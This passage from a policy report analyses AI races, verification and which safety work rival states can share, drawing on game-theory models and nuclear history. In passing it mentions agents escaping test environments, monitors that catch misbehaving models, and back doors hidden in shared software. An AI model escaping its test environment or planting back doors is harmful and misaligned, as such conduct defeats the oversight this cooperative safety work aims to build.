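| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Screening DNA orders, if a buyer can go to the one company that doesn't screen | Somebody can't or won't keep up |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | A published method for detecting deception in a model | Everyone waits for somebody else |

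Preventing a serious accident is close to a weakest-link problem. Suppose three developers have a 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 chance of avoiding an accident that would harm everyone, and that their accidents are independent. The chance that none of them has one is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405

Raising the weakest developer to 0.9 increases the joint chance to 0.729, while making one of the strong developers perfect increases it to only 0.45. The improvement at the weak developer is larger, but each percentage point of safety also has more effect there, adding 0.81 points to the joint chance compared with 0.45 at a strong developer.

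For this kind of risk, a careful developer might best spend its safety budget on improving a competitor's safeguards. An American company might have to help a Chinese one, or a rich country might have to pay for security staff in a poorer one. Voters and shareholders may object to both. Helping the weakest developer also isn't the best investment if that developer ignores advice or if improving its safeguards is very expensive.

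A new safety method is closer to a best-shot good. Once one laboratory finds and publishes it, others can use it, and ten inferior methods add little. The useful agreement here is about who should do the research and how the others will help pay for it.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules with people who contributed in turn. As theory predicts, participants free rode (benefited from others' contributions without contributing) least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Anyone who contributes nothing under the weakest-link rule reduces the shared benefit to nothing for everyone, including themselves, whereas one large contribution by somebody else is enough under the best-shot rule.

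These results suggest that parties who understand a weakest-link risk should be fairly willing to help reduce it. The results are less encouraging about competing parties, because a developer that cuts corners may gain customers or military power. This gain is the central assumption of race models.

### Races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. The model works as follows:

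- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Every team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

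The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, a team can overtake a more skilled one by skipping precautions.

A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If n teams compete and none knows how capable any team is, including itself, these effects balance when each team sets its safety at μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent.

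The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, with some exceptions when teams know only their own capability. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a close rival has reason to cut its precautions.

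Later work partly reversed the finding about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. In their model, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead makes victory very likely. This matters when safety institutes publish national comparisons, such as the American centre's estimate that China was about eight months behind. Whether such an estimate eases a race or speeds it up depends on how much of an advantage the competitors think an eight-month lead gives.

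#### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) added time to the problem. Two states gain knowledge of a technology by chance, moving from level 1 to level 3, at which a state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. In each period they decide whether to use it, and may choose a weaker version that they understand better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

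In this model, safety research can backfire through risk compensation, where people take more risks when they feel better protected. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is low and each use of a state's most powerful version of the technology carries a set risk of disaster. When that risk is below about 17 per cent, both states use their most powerful versions throughout. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader can hold back too, and the states use a safer version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore encourage both states to use technology they had been avoiding, and raise the overall chance of disaster.

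The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may use their most powerful technology whatever the risk. If they would use it anyway, making it safer helps, so the case for sharing a small safety improvement can be stronger between enemies than between mild rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until those results can reduce the danger substantially.

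*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that a race can become less dangerous as it gets closer. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but has a realistic chance of winning may gamble on technology it does not yet understand. If it catches up, it can compete more safely, and the shared risk falls. A state too far behind to win has no reason to gamble.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their willingness to take risks did not explain the pattern by itself. The experiment is useful evidence about how people behave under competition, but its participants did not answer to voters, shareholders or safety staff, as the leaders of governments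 and companies do.

#### Newer models of the AI race

Most other modelling from 2025 and 2026 works out the consequences of assumptions without testing them against behaviour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down alone loses security, so both states keep safety to a minimum.

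The same formula shows what a joint slowdown could achieve. Suppose both states have a capability of 10 and each counts its rival's capability as heavily as its own, so each has a security score of 0. If one slows to 8 alone, its score falls to −2. If both slow to 8, both scores remain 0 and the states gain time for safety work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect a net loss. For example, if leading the race has an expected value of −2 and following has −5, a state will try to lead. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these incentives unchanged.

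Events in 2026 only partly fit the pessimistic models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training on their own, which a developer in a pure Prisoner's Dilemma would not do. Because the pauses were short, they suggest that companies will accept a small competitive loss for safety, but they are little evidence of whether companies would accept a large one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the quantities that determine whether a state would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If losing the race is also worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth:

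(1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the first to break the agreement wins) × (value of winning)

Suppose winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If others detect a breach quickly, the first state to break the agreement might have only a 50 per cent chance of winning. Breaking it is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, so the state keeps the agreement. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.44, and the state will break it unless it thinks catastrophe is much more likely. At a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, the value of breaking it falls to 0.96.

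Two governments with identical values could behave differently because one fears a catastrophe more than the other. Evidence about loss of control could therefore make an agreement more stable even if nobody's values changed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

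Faster detection makes cheating less attractive, but the inspections it requires can reveal more than cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must let one side detect the other's violations without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

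Suppose a government would gain 3 from cheating on an agreement if nobody noticed and lose 1 if inspectors caught it. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 75 per cent, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation reveals secrets that the other side could use. No level of inspection would then both deter cheating and protect those secrets, so there is no deal. If engineers found a less revealing method that raised the safe limit to 80 per cent, any level between 75 and 80 per cent would work.

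In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can reach three results:

- If a state can detect cheating well enough with its own spies and satellites, it can make a deal without inspections.
- If it needs the other side's cooperation and the inspections are safe enough, the two can make a deal with inspections.
- If inspections would have to be so thorough that they threatened the inspected side, there is no deal.

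In the model, the states could always reach an agreement if transparency did not conflict with security, however tempting it was to cheat. They could monitor each other perfectly, so a cheater would gain no head start.

Coe and Vaynman give Iraq in the 1990s as one example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, they argue, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships, and each could count the others' through ordinary espionage.

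AI looks more like the difficult cases. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be intrusive when the item being limited is small, quick to produce or similar to a civilian product, and they cite cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. They also expect inspections to be more dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place. A frontier developer may hold its model weights, training methods and customers' data on connected systems, so an inspector checking whether it ran the promised safety tests might learn how to copy the model.

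AI's civilian value also makes agreement harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit military competition in a technology without limiting its civilian uses. A large training run could produce a medical research tool or a cyber weapon, and an inspector who only counts chips can't tell which.

Some safety commitments are easier to verify than others. A promise to limit the number of large data centres is relatively easy to check from outside, because the buildings are big and use a lot of electricity. A promise to spend a third of the research budget on safety is much harder to check, because the answer depends on what counts as safety. Governments that start with easily verified promises may therefore neglect more important ones.

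### Ways to make agreement easier

#### Side payments

A party that gains a lot from an agreement can compensate one that gains less. In the choice between cyber misuse and loss of control, government 1 could give government 2 half a unit in return for accepting X, leaving each with 2.5.

Payments can also strengthen a weakest link. Suppose an accident at any of the three developers would cost each of them $100 million. Raising the weakest developer's chance of avoiding an accident from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the overall chance of an accident by 32.4 percentage points, which is worth $32.4 million to each developer. The two stronger developers would together gain from paying anything less than $64.8 million for that improvement. But once developers know such payments are available, some may exaggerate their difficulties or delay improvements they would have made anyway.

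Paying a rival to stop racing works badly when neither side can enforce a contract. Stafford and Trager explain that a developer paid in one lump sum can take the money and keep racing. If the payments are regular, the leader no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal.

They suggest that the leader share some of its technology instead, while the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly exchanges civilian technology for restraint. In the model, such deals can survive imperfect monitoring, but they are not always possible. When the reward for coming first is high, a deal requires that the gap between the rivals be neither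 too small nor too large. The leader also has to accept a stronger competitor, and a government that sees its lead as a security interest may refuse.

#### Issue linkage

Parties can combine two deals that would each fail alone. Suppose an agreement on weapons tests would leave one government 4 units better off and another 1 unit worse off, and an agreement on computing access would do the reverse. Each government would reject the deal that leaves it worse off, but a package of both would leave each 3 units better off.

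Linking issues in one package suits disputes about values, because neither side has to change its mind about which harm is worse. But a package gives more ministries and companies a stake, so more of them can block it, and a quarrel over one part can end cooperation on the others. If the United States and China linked AI safety to chips or trade, any change in their trade relations could disrupt safety work.

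#### Small groups

Larger groups have more pairs of members who might disagree, with 3 pairs in a group of three and 45 in a group of ten. Small groups can also choose members with similar priorities and more easily notice who is not contributing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging AI teams to merge because, in their model, fewer teams usually means less risk.

A small group is well suited to a best-shot problem. Three countries could finance an expensive safety experiment and publish the results, even though other countries would benefit without paying. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described a similar imbalance in military alliances. For a weakest-link problem, the group has to include whoever is most likely to cause an accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial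 general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had little chance of reaching the frontier, but a group of careful governments could still leave out a developer that could cause an accident.

#### Outside options

An outside option is what a party can get without an agreement. Suppose government 2 can get 2.2 by working with somebody else. It will reject X, which gives it only 2, so government 1 must either accept Y or pay government 2 to accept X. If both governments could get 2.6 elsewhere, they would need at least 5.2 between them. Either joint project produces only 5, so no payment from one to the other could get both to agree.

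Changing what members would get without an agreement can therefore make one easier or harder to reach. If a group is ready to go ahead without a reluctant member, that member can gain less by holding out. Governments could also make going alone less attractive, for example by buying only from developers that accept common tests. But a powerful country with a large market and its own AI companies has good alternatives to an agreement, so it can insist on its own priorities or walk away.

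### Where the models do not fit AI

Race models usually assume that somebody wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If a lead brings only a temporary advantage, the value of winning falls and an agreement is easier to keep. They also argue that racing raises the danger of nuclear instability and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. AI is also a general-purpose technology, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes, and countries can lead in some uses while trailing in others, unlike with a weapon that a state either has or lacks.

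The players in the models are also simpler than real ones. The models usually represent a government as a single decision-maker, although private companies do most frontier development and often disagree with their governments. Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as independent of the others', but developers publish research and copy one another's methods, and employees can take knowledge with them when they change companies.

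Many of the models assume that safety work slows a developer down. Delaying a training run does, but reinforcement learning from human feedback made AI systems both safer and more useful. Competitors will do safety work that also improves their products without an agreement. An agreement adds most where safety work holds a developer back and customers don't notice it.

Most race models treat safety as a single quantity, so they cannot show how competition affects the division of effort between different risks. If filters against misuse take little time and research on controlling a developer's own models takes a lot, a developer under pressure would probably keep the filters and cut the research. Developers' relatively strong work on misuse filters fits that prediction, although they may favour filters because the effects are easier to measure.

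## Which safety work can rivals share?

Rivals can probably agree on common rules and share incident reports and methods for checking each other's claims at fairly low risk. It is riskier for them to share computing equipment or jointly test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. This ranking rests mainly on expert judgement, though the history of nuclear cooperation gives it some support. That history also shows that politics can end a joint project even when the work is fairly safe to share.

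### Why rivals share technology

Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why states cooperate with rivals on important technologies. Some dangers cross borders, so no state can deal with them alone. A leading state may give away a safety device because an accident abroad would hurt it too. States may also pool money for projects that none could afford alone, such as the International Space Station.

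Rivals sometimes cooperate to reduce suspicion. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carry only approved sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own, so each side knows in advance how much the other will see.

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Universities usually have to check a partner's identity and military links, and consult sanctions and export-control lists. They learn a lot about the partner from these checks, but little about whether a particular safety project would make the partner's AI more powerful. Bucknall and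 colleagues designed their framework to assess that risk.

### Four risks of working with a rival

A common objection to joint safety research is that any advances in AI capabilities it produces as a by-product would benefit every country. A government that fears powerful AI in general might not want anyone to do this research, including its own scientists.

A project can also help the rival in particular. The state that is ahead usually has more to teach, and its partner may learn from the results or from the people and equipment it encounters during the project.

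Some projects could expose secrets that are not about AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's electricity grid may need to know where the grid is weak, and few governments would share that with a rival.

Finally, cooperation can give a partner a chance to commit sabotage. The partner might hide a back door (a secret way in) in shared software, or use shared computing power to cause harm.

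Bucknall and colleagues rated each risk for four kinds of technical work.

| Area | Advances everyone's capabilities | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification:** checking claims about models, chips or data centres | Minimal. The work mostly confirms claims, and partners can avoid the parts that might improve a model. | Minimal. Partners can limit the checks to properties that everyone already knows about. | Minimal to moderate. Building checks into chips could reveal how the chips work, but some methods do not depend on the chip's design. | Minimal to moderate. A partner could hide a back door and use it to fake compliance. Open code and rewards for finding flaws reduce the risk. |
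| **Protocols:** written procedures and good practice | Minimal. Partners write down what is already known. | Minimal. They can keep to knowledge that all of them have. | Minimal. They can leave out topics that touch on national security. | Minimal. Nobody handles an AI system, though states have used standards to favour their own interests. |
| **Infrastructure:** shared computers and research software | Minimal to moderate. General tools help ordinary AI development too, but are not essential to it. | Minimal to moderate. A rival could use the tools for its own models, but its partners might notice. | Moderate. Partners may have to explain how their existing national systems work. | Moderate. A partner could misuse computing power or plant a back door. |
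| **Evaluations:** methods for testing models | Minimal to moderate. Testers look for ways to get the best out of a model, but ordinary development adds far more. | Minimal to moderate. The rival may learn better ways to draw out a model's abilities. | Moderate. Tests for weapons or cyberattacks use specialist knowledge. | Minimal to moderate. Sharing test questions is fairly safe. Giving a rival access to a model is riskier, though it would struggle to do harm completely unnoticed. |

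#### Why protocols and verification come out ahead

Protocols have the lowest rating for every risk because developing them is mostly a matter of agreeing on how to use existing knowledge. For example, governments could adopt a common definition of an "AI incident". They would also have to decide how serious an incident must be to require a report, what the report should include, and who receives it. None of this requires a developer to reveal how its model works.

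Governments could also agree on a standard for protecting model weights from theft. Each developer would keep its security measures secret, and an outside body would check that they met the standard. Nuclear inspections are a precedent for such checks.

The main danger with protocols is political. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so whoever shapes a standard can gain an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations largely pushed through an international body, and that China could then apply to foreign companies. They consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

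Verification is relatively safe to share because an inspector can often check a claim without learning much else. Asking what data a developer used to train a model could reveal commercially valuable information, but if the developer has already named the data, inspectors only need to find out whether the claim is true.

Verification also benefits from joint work in a way that most research does not. A government would have little reason to trust a monitoring device that its rival had designed alone. If both sides help build the device from the start, each side can look for tricks and check that it works with its own equipment.

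Verification methods are still immature, however. Mathematical proofs that software meets its specification do not yet work for language models or complex autonomous agents. Methods for checking how a developer used its chips are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Rivals could start joint research on verification now, but they could not yet rely on the results to enforce an ambitious agreement.

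#### Safer parts of the riskier areas

Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations. Rivals could work together to test models for false or biased answers without sharing military knowledge. They could also work on tests in many languages, which need expertise from many countries. Another useful project would be finding out when a model scores well only because the test questions were in its training data.

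Rivals could share testing software, as the Network's members did with Inspect and Moonshot. They might also compare how well monitoring systems catch a misbehaving model, which seems less risky than measuring what the model can do.

Methods for measuring a model's abilities are more sensitive to share because testers try to find the most a model can do, and a technique that gets better results in a test can also improve the product. Researchers found, for example, that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their systems.

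#### What the ratings leave out

The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how often joint projects leaked secrets or study the benefits of cooperation. Low risk may sometimes mean that the partners exchange little of value. A shared glossary, for example, is nearly harmless but might not prevent any accidents. A joint test for biological dangers is riskier, but it might find a serious danger. Allies such as the United States and Britain have accepted the risks of joint testing.

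The four areas are also broad. Evaluations, for example, include both tests for biased answers and tests of whether a model can attack a power station. A bias test has more in common with a written protocol than with an attack test. A government would do better to assess individual projects than to approve or ban a whole area.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) uses the history of such safety technologies to explain why states can share some of them with rivals but not others.

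Ding argues that complexity affects whether a transfer is possible. A state can explain a simple device in general terms, and its rival's engineers can build their own version. A complex device requires detailed designs and practical know-how, which experts often pass on only by working together. Each extra detail may also reveal something about the helping state's weapons. Complex transfers therefore depend much more on trust between the two sides' experts. His cases concern American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia.

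#### The Soviet Union

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had an interest in better Soviet locks. The early devices were also simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, and Soviet weapons engineers were capable enough to install them without American help. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact between the two countries helped make this cooperation possible.

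#### China

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site in the early 1980s and brought home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The US Department of Energy refused, saying that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

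By 1994 Los Alamos scientists suspected, without proof, that Russia had helped China with the locks. If so, the refusal had delayed a safety improvement and left the United States with no part in it.

#### Pakistan

American officials also considered sharing the locks with Pakistan but decided against it. According to RAND, they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them, increasing the overall danger. Pakistani officials reportedly worried that an American device might contain a hidden off switch. Permissive action links had also become more sophisticated since the 1960s, which made them harder to explain without discussing the weapon around them.

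#### Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists gave Russia much more detailed help with nuclear safety and security, partly under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The two countries' weapons laboratories worked directly with each other. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, describes the two sides as peers. Together they had conducted well over 1,700 nuclear tests, compared with about 45 by China, so each had a lot to offer the other.

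#### How strong the evidence is

The four cases fit the argument about complexity, but they are few, and they also differed in other ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so it could not have stopped the United States from helping the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but officials later cited it when they refused to help China. Russia in the 1990s was also weaker and less hostile than the Soviet Union had been.

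The role of earlier contact is also uncertain. RAND attributes the failure to share with China and Pakistan partly to a lack of contact between experts. Yet Chinese delegations had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and American officials still allowed only narrow cooperation with China's weapons scientists in the 1990s. Complex work may require contact between experts, but that contact does not ensure that governments will permit the work.

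### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. The experiment shows that rivals can sometimes share something complex if they tightly limit what each side learns.

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (150,000 tonnes of TNT). The United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Soviet Union preferred to estimate an explosion's size from the seismic waves it sent through the ground. The United States wanted to put a cable in a hole near the explosive. The shock wave would crush the cable, and how fast the cable shortened would show the explosion's size.

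The two sides tried both methods at an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They agreed on the equipment beforehand, and the visitors were there to measure each explosion's size without learning how the device worked. Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping to advance arms control agreements. The treaty finally took effect in 1990.

Scientists from each country had to work at the other's test site, so a written description would not have been enough. But the visitors needed only one number, and both governments already knew what it meant. Some AI claims also concern a single number, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run. An inspector might need to see much more to check claims that cannot be reduced to one number, such as a claim that a model is safe.

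### How US-China nuclear security cooperation collapsed

American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal programme in the mid-1990s. Hecker wanted it to start with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust. Officials from six parts of the US government oversaw the work and limited it mainly to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and securing nuclear material.

Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The subject was a fairly safe choice by the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, since better guards and records do not make a bomb more powerful.

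The programme ended because of a separate dispute over whether China had stolen American nuclear secrets. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox first investigated whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. It then looked at the nuclear laboratories, because a Chinese source had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China had details of American warheads. In its 1999 report, the committee said that China had stolen designs for the most advanced warheads.

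An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also pointed out that contacts between the laboratories could help with safety and with preventing the spread of weapons, and urged the government to assess them separately. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

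China's weapons scientists suspended direct work with the American laboratories. When both sides explored restarting it a few years later, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency could get officials in Washington to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial, and the programme never resumed.

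#### What survived

Civilian cooperation lasted longer. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016, the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing.

Experts outside government also kept talking. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a Stanford University programme that ran from 2014 until the pandemic stopped it in 2020. To avoid handing over technology, the participants discussed what a security system should protect against and what it would have to do, but did not design one. In one phase they acted out scenarios involving a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with an ordinary explosive.

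This approach could work for AI. For example, researchers from rival countries could describe how an AI agent might escape from a test environment and agree on what a monitoring system should detect. Each country would then build its own system.

Official cooperation has since broken down again. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, writes that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026 it helped bring experts from both countries to the training centre outside Beijing, where they discussed using AI to protect nuclear sites, security at new kinds of reactor, and attacks by states on peaceful nuclear facilities. Such unofficial talks maintain relationships, but the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

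#### What each side gained

Hecker argues that the cooperation improved nuclear security in China. He says that when he raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues thought of it as mainly a foreign problem. After several visits and workshops they took it more seriously, and the Olympic security work followed. This is one participant's account, and the approaching Olympics would have given China a reason to act anyway.

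He also strongly supports the programme, which he helped create. He believes security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites, but says elsewhere that Americans cannot be sure how much the weapons laboratories adopted, because contact with them had ended.

The history also suggests that a government can miss a risk if it looks only at a project's topic. Hecker thinks that China was less interested in particular American secrets than in how American laboratories trained scientists and organised research. This knowledge could help a weapons programme for decades, even if every conversation was about an unclassified subject. American scientists also got a rare look inside China's nuclear weapons establishment, but the United States lost that view when the joint programme ended.

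For AI, the equivalent might be an exchange on how to run a good safety institute. It would involve no model weights or training methods, but a government could use what it learned about recruiting and managing researchers to improve its AI industry.

### What fits in a paper and what needs access

Combining Ding's distinction between simple and complex technologies with the ratings for AI research gives only a rough guide, because no one has tested the combination on a large number of AI projects.

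| Safety work | What the partner needs | Prospects between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions, reporting rules, steps for managing risk | A document | Good |
| The general idea behind a safeguard, such as a filter on questions and answers | A paper and competent engineers | Good if the idea does little to improve the model |
| Tests for bias or false answers, and the software to run them | Files to download | Good |
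| Checks on chips or data centres | Trials on real equipment | Possible if the check measures something narrow |
| Tests of an unreleased model for biological or cyber abilities | Access to the model and specialist knowledge | Poor |
| Research on the inner workings of a closed model | Access to the weights, or close supervision by the developer | Poor |

Even the work at the top of the table depends on the partner's skill. Other developers can get the main idea from Anthropic's published account of its filters, but they still have to collect examples, train their own filters and avoid blocking too many harmless questions. Chinese laboratories could do this without American help, but a small institute in a poorer country might need months of practical support. A method that rivals can share by publishing it may therefore be of little use to countries with fewer engineers.

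Open-weight models make some hands-on work easier. American and Chinese researchers could study the same public model on their own computers and compare findings, without either side needing access to a secret system. They could test monitoring methods this way or try to repeat each other's results. But findings from a public model may not apply to the most capable closed ones.

Secure test environments might also help. In principle, one party could supply a model and another the test questions, without either seeing what the other supplied. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials that kept the test data private. Rivals would still have to trust the environment, so they might need to build and inspect it together.

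Verification is rated fairly low for risk, but it is often complex, and the partners may need to handle the same equipment. The Joint Verification Experiment suggests that rivals can do this after detailed negotiations, so those who might want an agreement on computing power in a few years have a reason to start the technical work early.

The best safety methods for rivals to share are easy to explain and of little use for anything except safety. A permissive action link does not make a nuclear explosion larger, so the United States lost little by explaining it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is also easy to describe in a paper, but sharing it is riskier because it makes AI systems more useful as well as safer.

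### Does agreeing on priorities cost anything?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus holds that an agreement on research priorities helps every party, with little or no competitive disadvantage. This is plausible for the agreement itself, because anyone can read a published list of priorities, and a government that signs it can still decide what research to share and with whom.

Costs may appear once the research begins. RAND describes three ways in which safety work can help a competitor:

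- Some methods have two uses from the start. Developers can use human feedback to train a model towards freedom and equality, or towards Chinese Communist Party ideology.
- A developer can repurpose other methods. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train it to do so.
- Safety research can lead to unexpected discoveries. Work on the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips.

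RAND also worries about risk compensation. A government that trusts its AI systems more may put them into weapons or power stations sooner. American officials had a similar fear that Pakistan would deploy its nuclear weapons sooner if they were safer.

Sharing a safety method can lead to more accidents if it encourages a country to use AI more widely. Suppose a country uses AI in 100 sensitive places, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, so it should expect one accident a year. A shared safety method cuts the chance to 0.6 per cent, but the country becomes more confident and uses AI in 200 places. It should now expect 1.2 accidents a year. Sharing would still have reduced accidents if the country had expanded to fewer than about 167 places.

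One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND partly accepts this, but thinks that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI development speeds up. RAND's argument is strongest for methods that greatly improve capabilities. A few months of secrecy may not be worth the added danger when a method improves capabilities only slightly and makes accidents much less likely.

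RAND prefers to discuss protocols and incident reporting and avoid technical help. Bucknall and colleagues also favor protocols but are more willing to include technical work on verification. RAND was considering the interests of the United States, which it saw as clearly ahead in technical safety, so a Chinese or neutral analyst might favor sharing different work. Even RAND's safer topics carry some risk, since good management rules could make a country confident enough to use AI more widely.

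A list of priorities can also favour one side if it determines where money goes. Suppose two governments, one with many more chips than the other, agree to fund research on the inner workings of models. The one with more chips may be able to turn the results into better products sooner, but the other might gain more from a discovery that makes models cheaper to run. Neither can be certain who will benefit, so the competitive risk is probably low for a general statement and higher for a funded programme.

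Incident reporting is a promising place to begin because the United States could also learn from China. According to RAND, in early 2025 all three of China's main AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system should work. China could explain which events companies report, what they leave out and how officials use the information, without discussing how companies build their models.

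## What have scientists and safety institutes agreed to work on?

Scientists from China, the United States and other countries have agreed on a long list of AI safety problems that need research, but not on which to tackle first. Government safety institutes have agreed mainly on how to run and report tests. These agreements came with very little money. The clearest exception is Britain's Alignment Project, which has raised more than £27 million from governments, companies and foundations for research on keeping AI systems under human direction.

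### A shared account of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared account of what researchers know about AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Governments nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. A government that backs the report therefore supports the process without promising to accept the findings.

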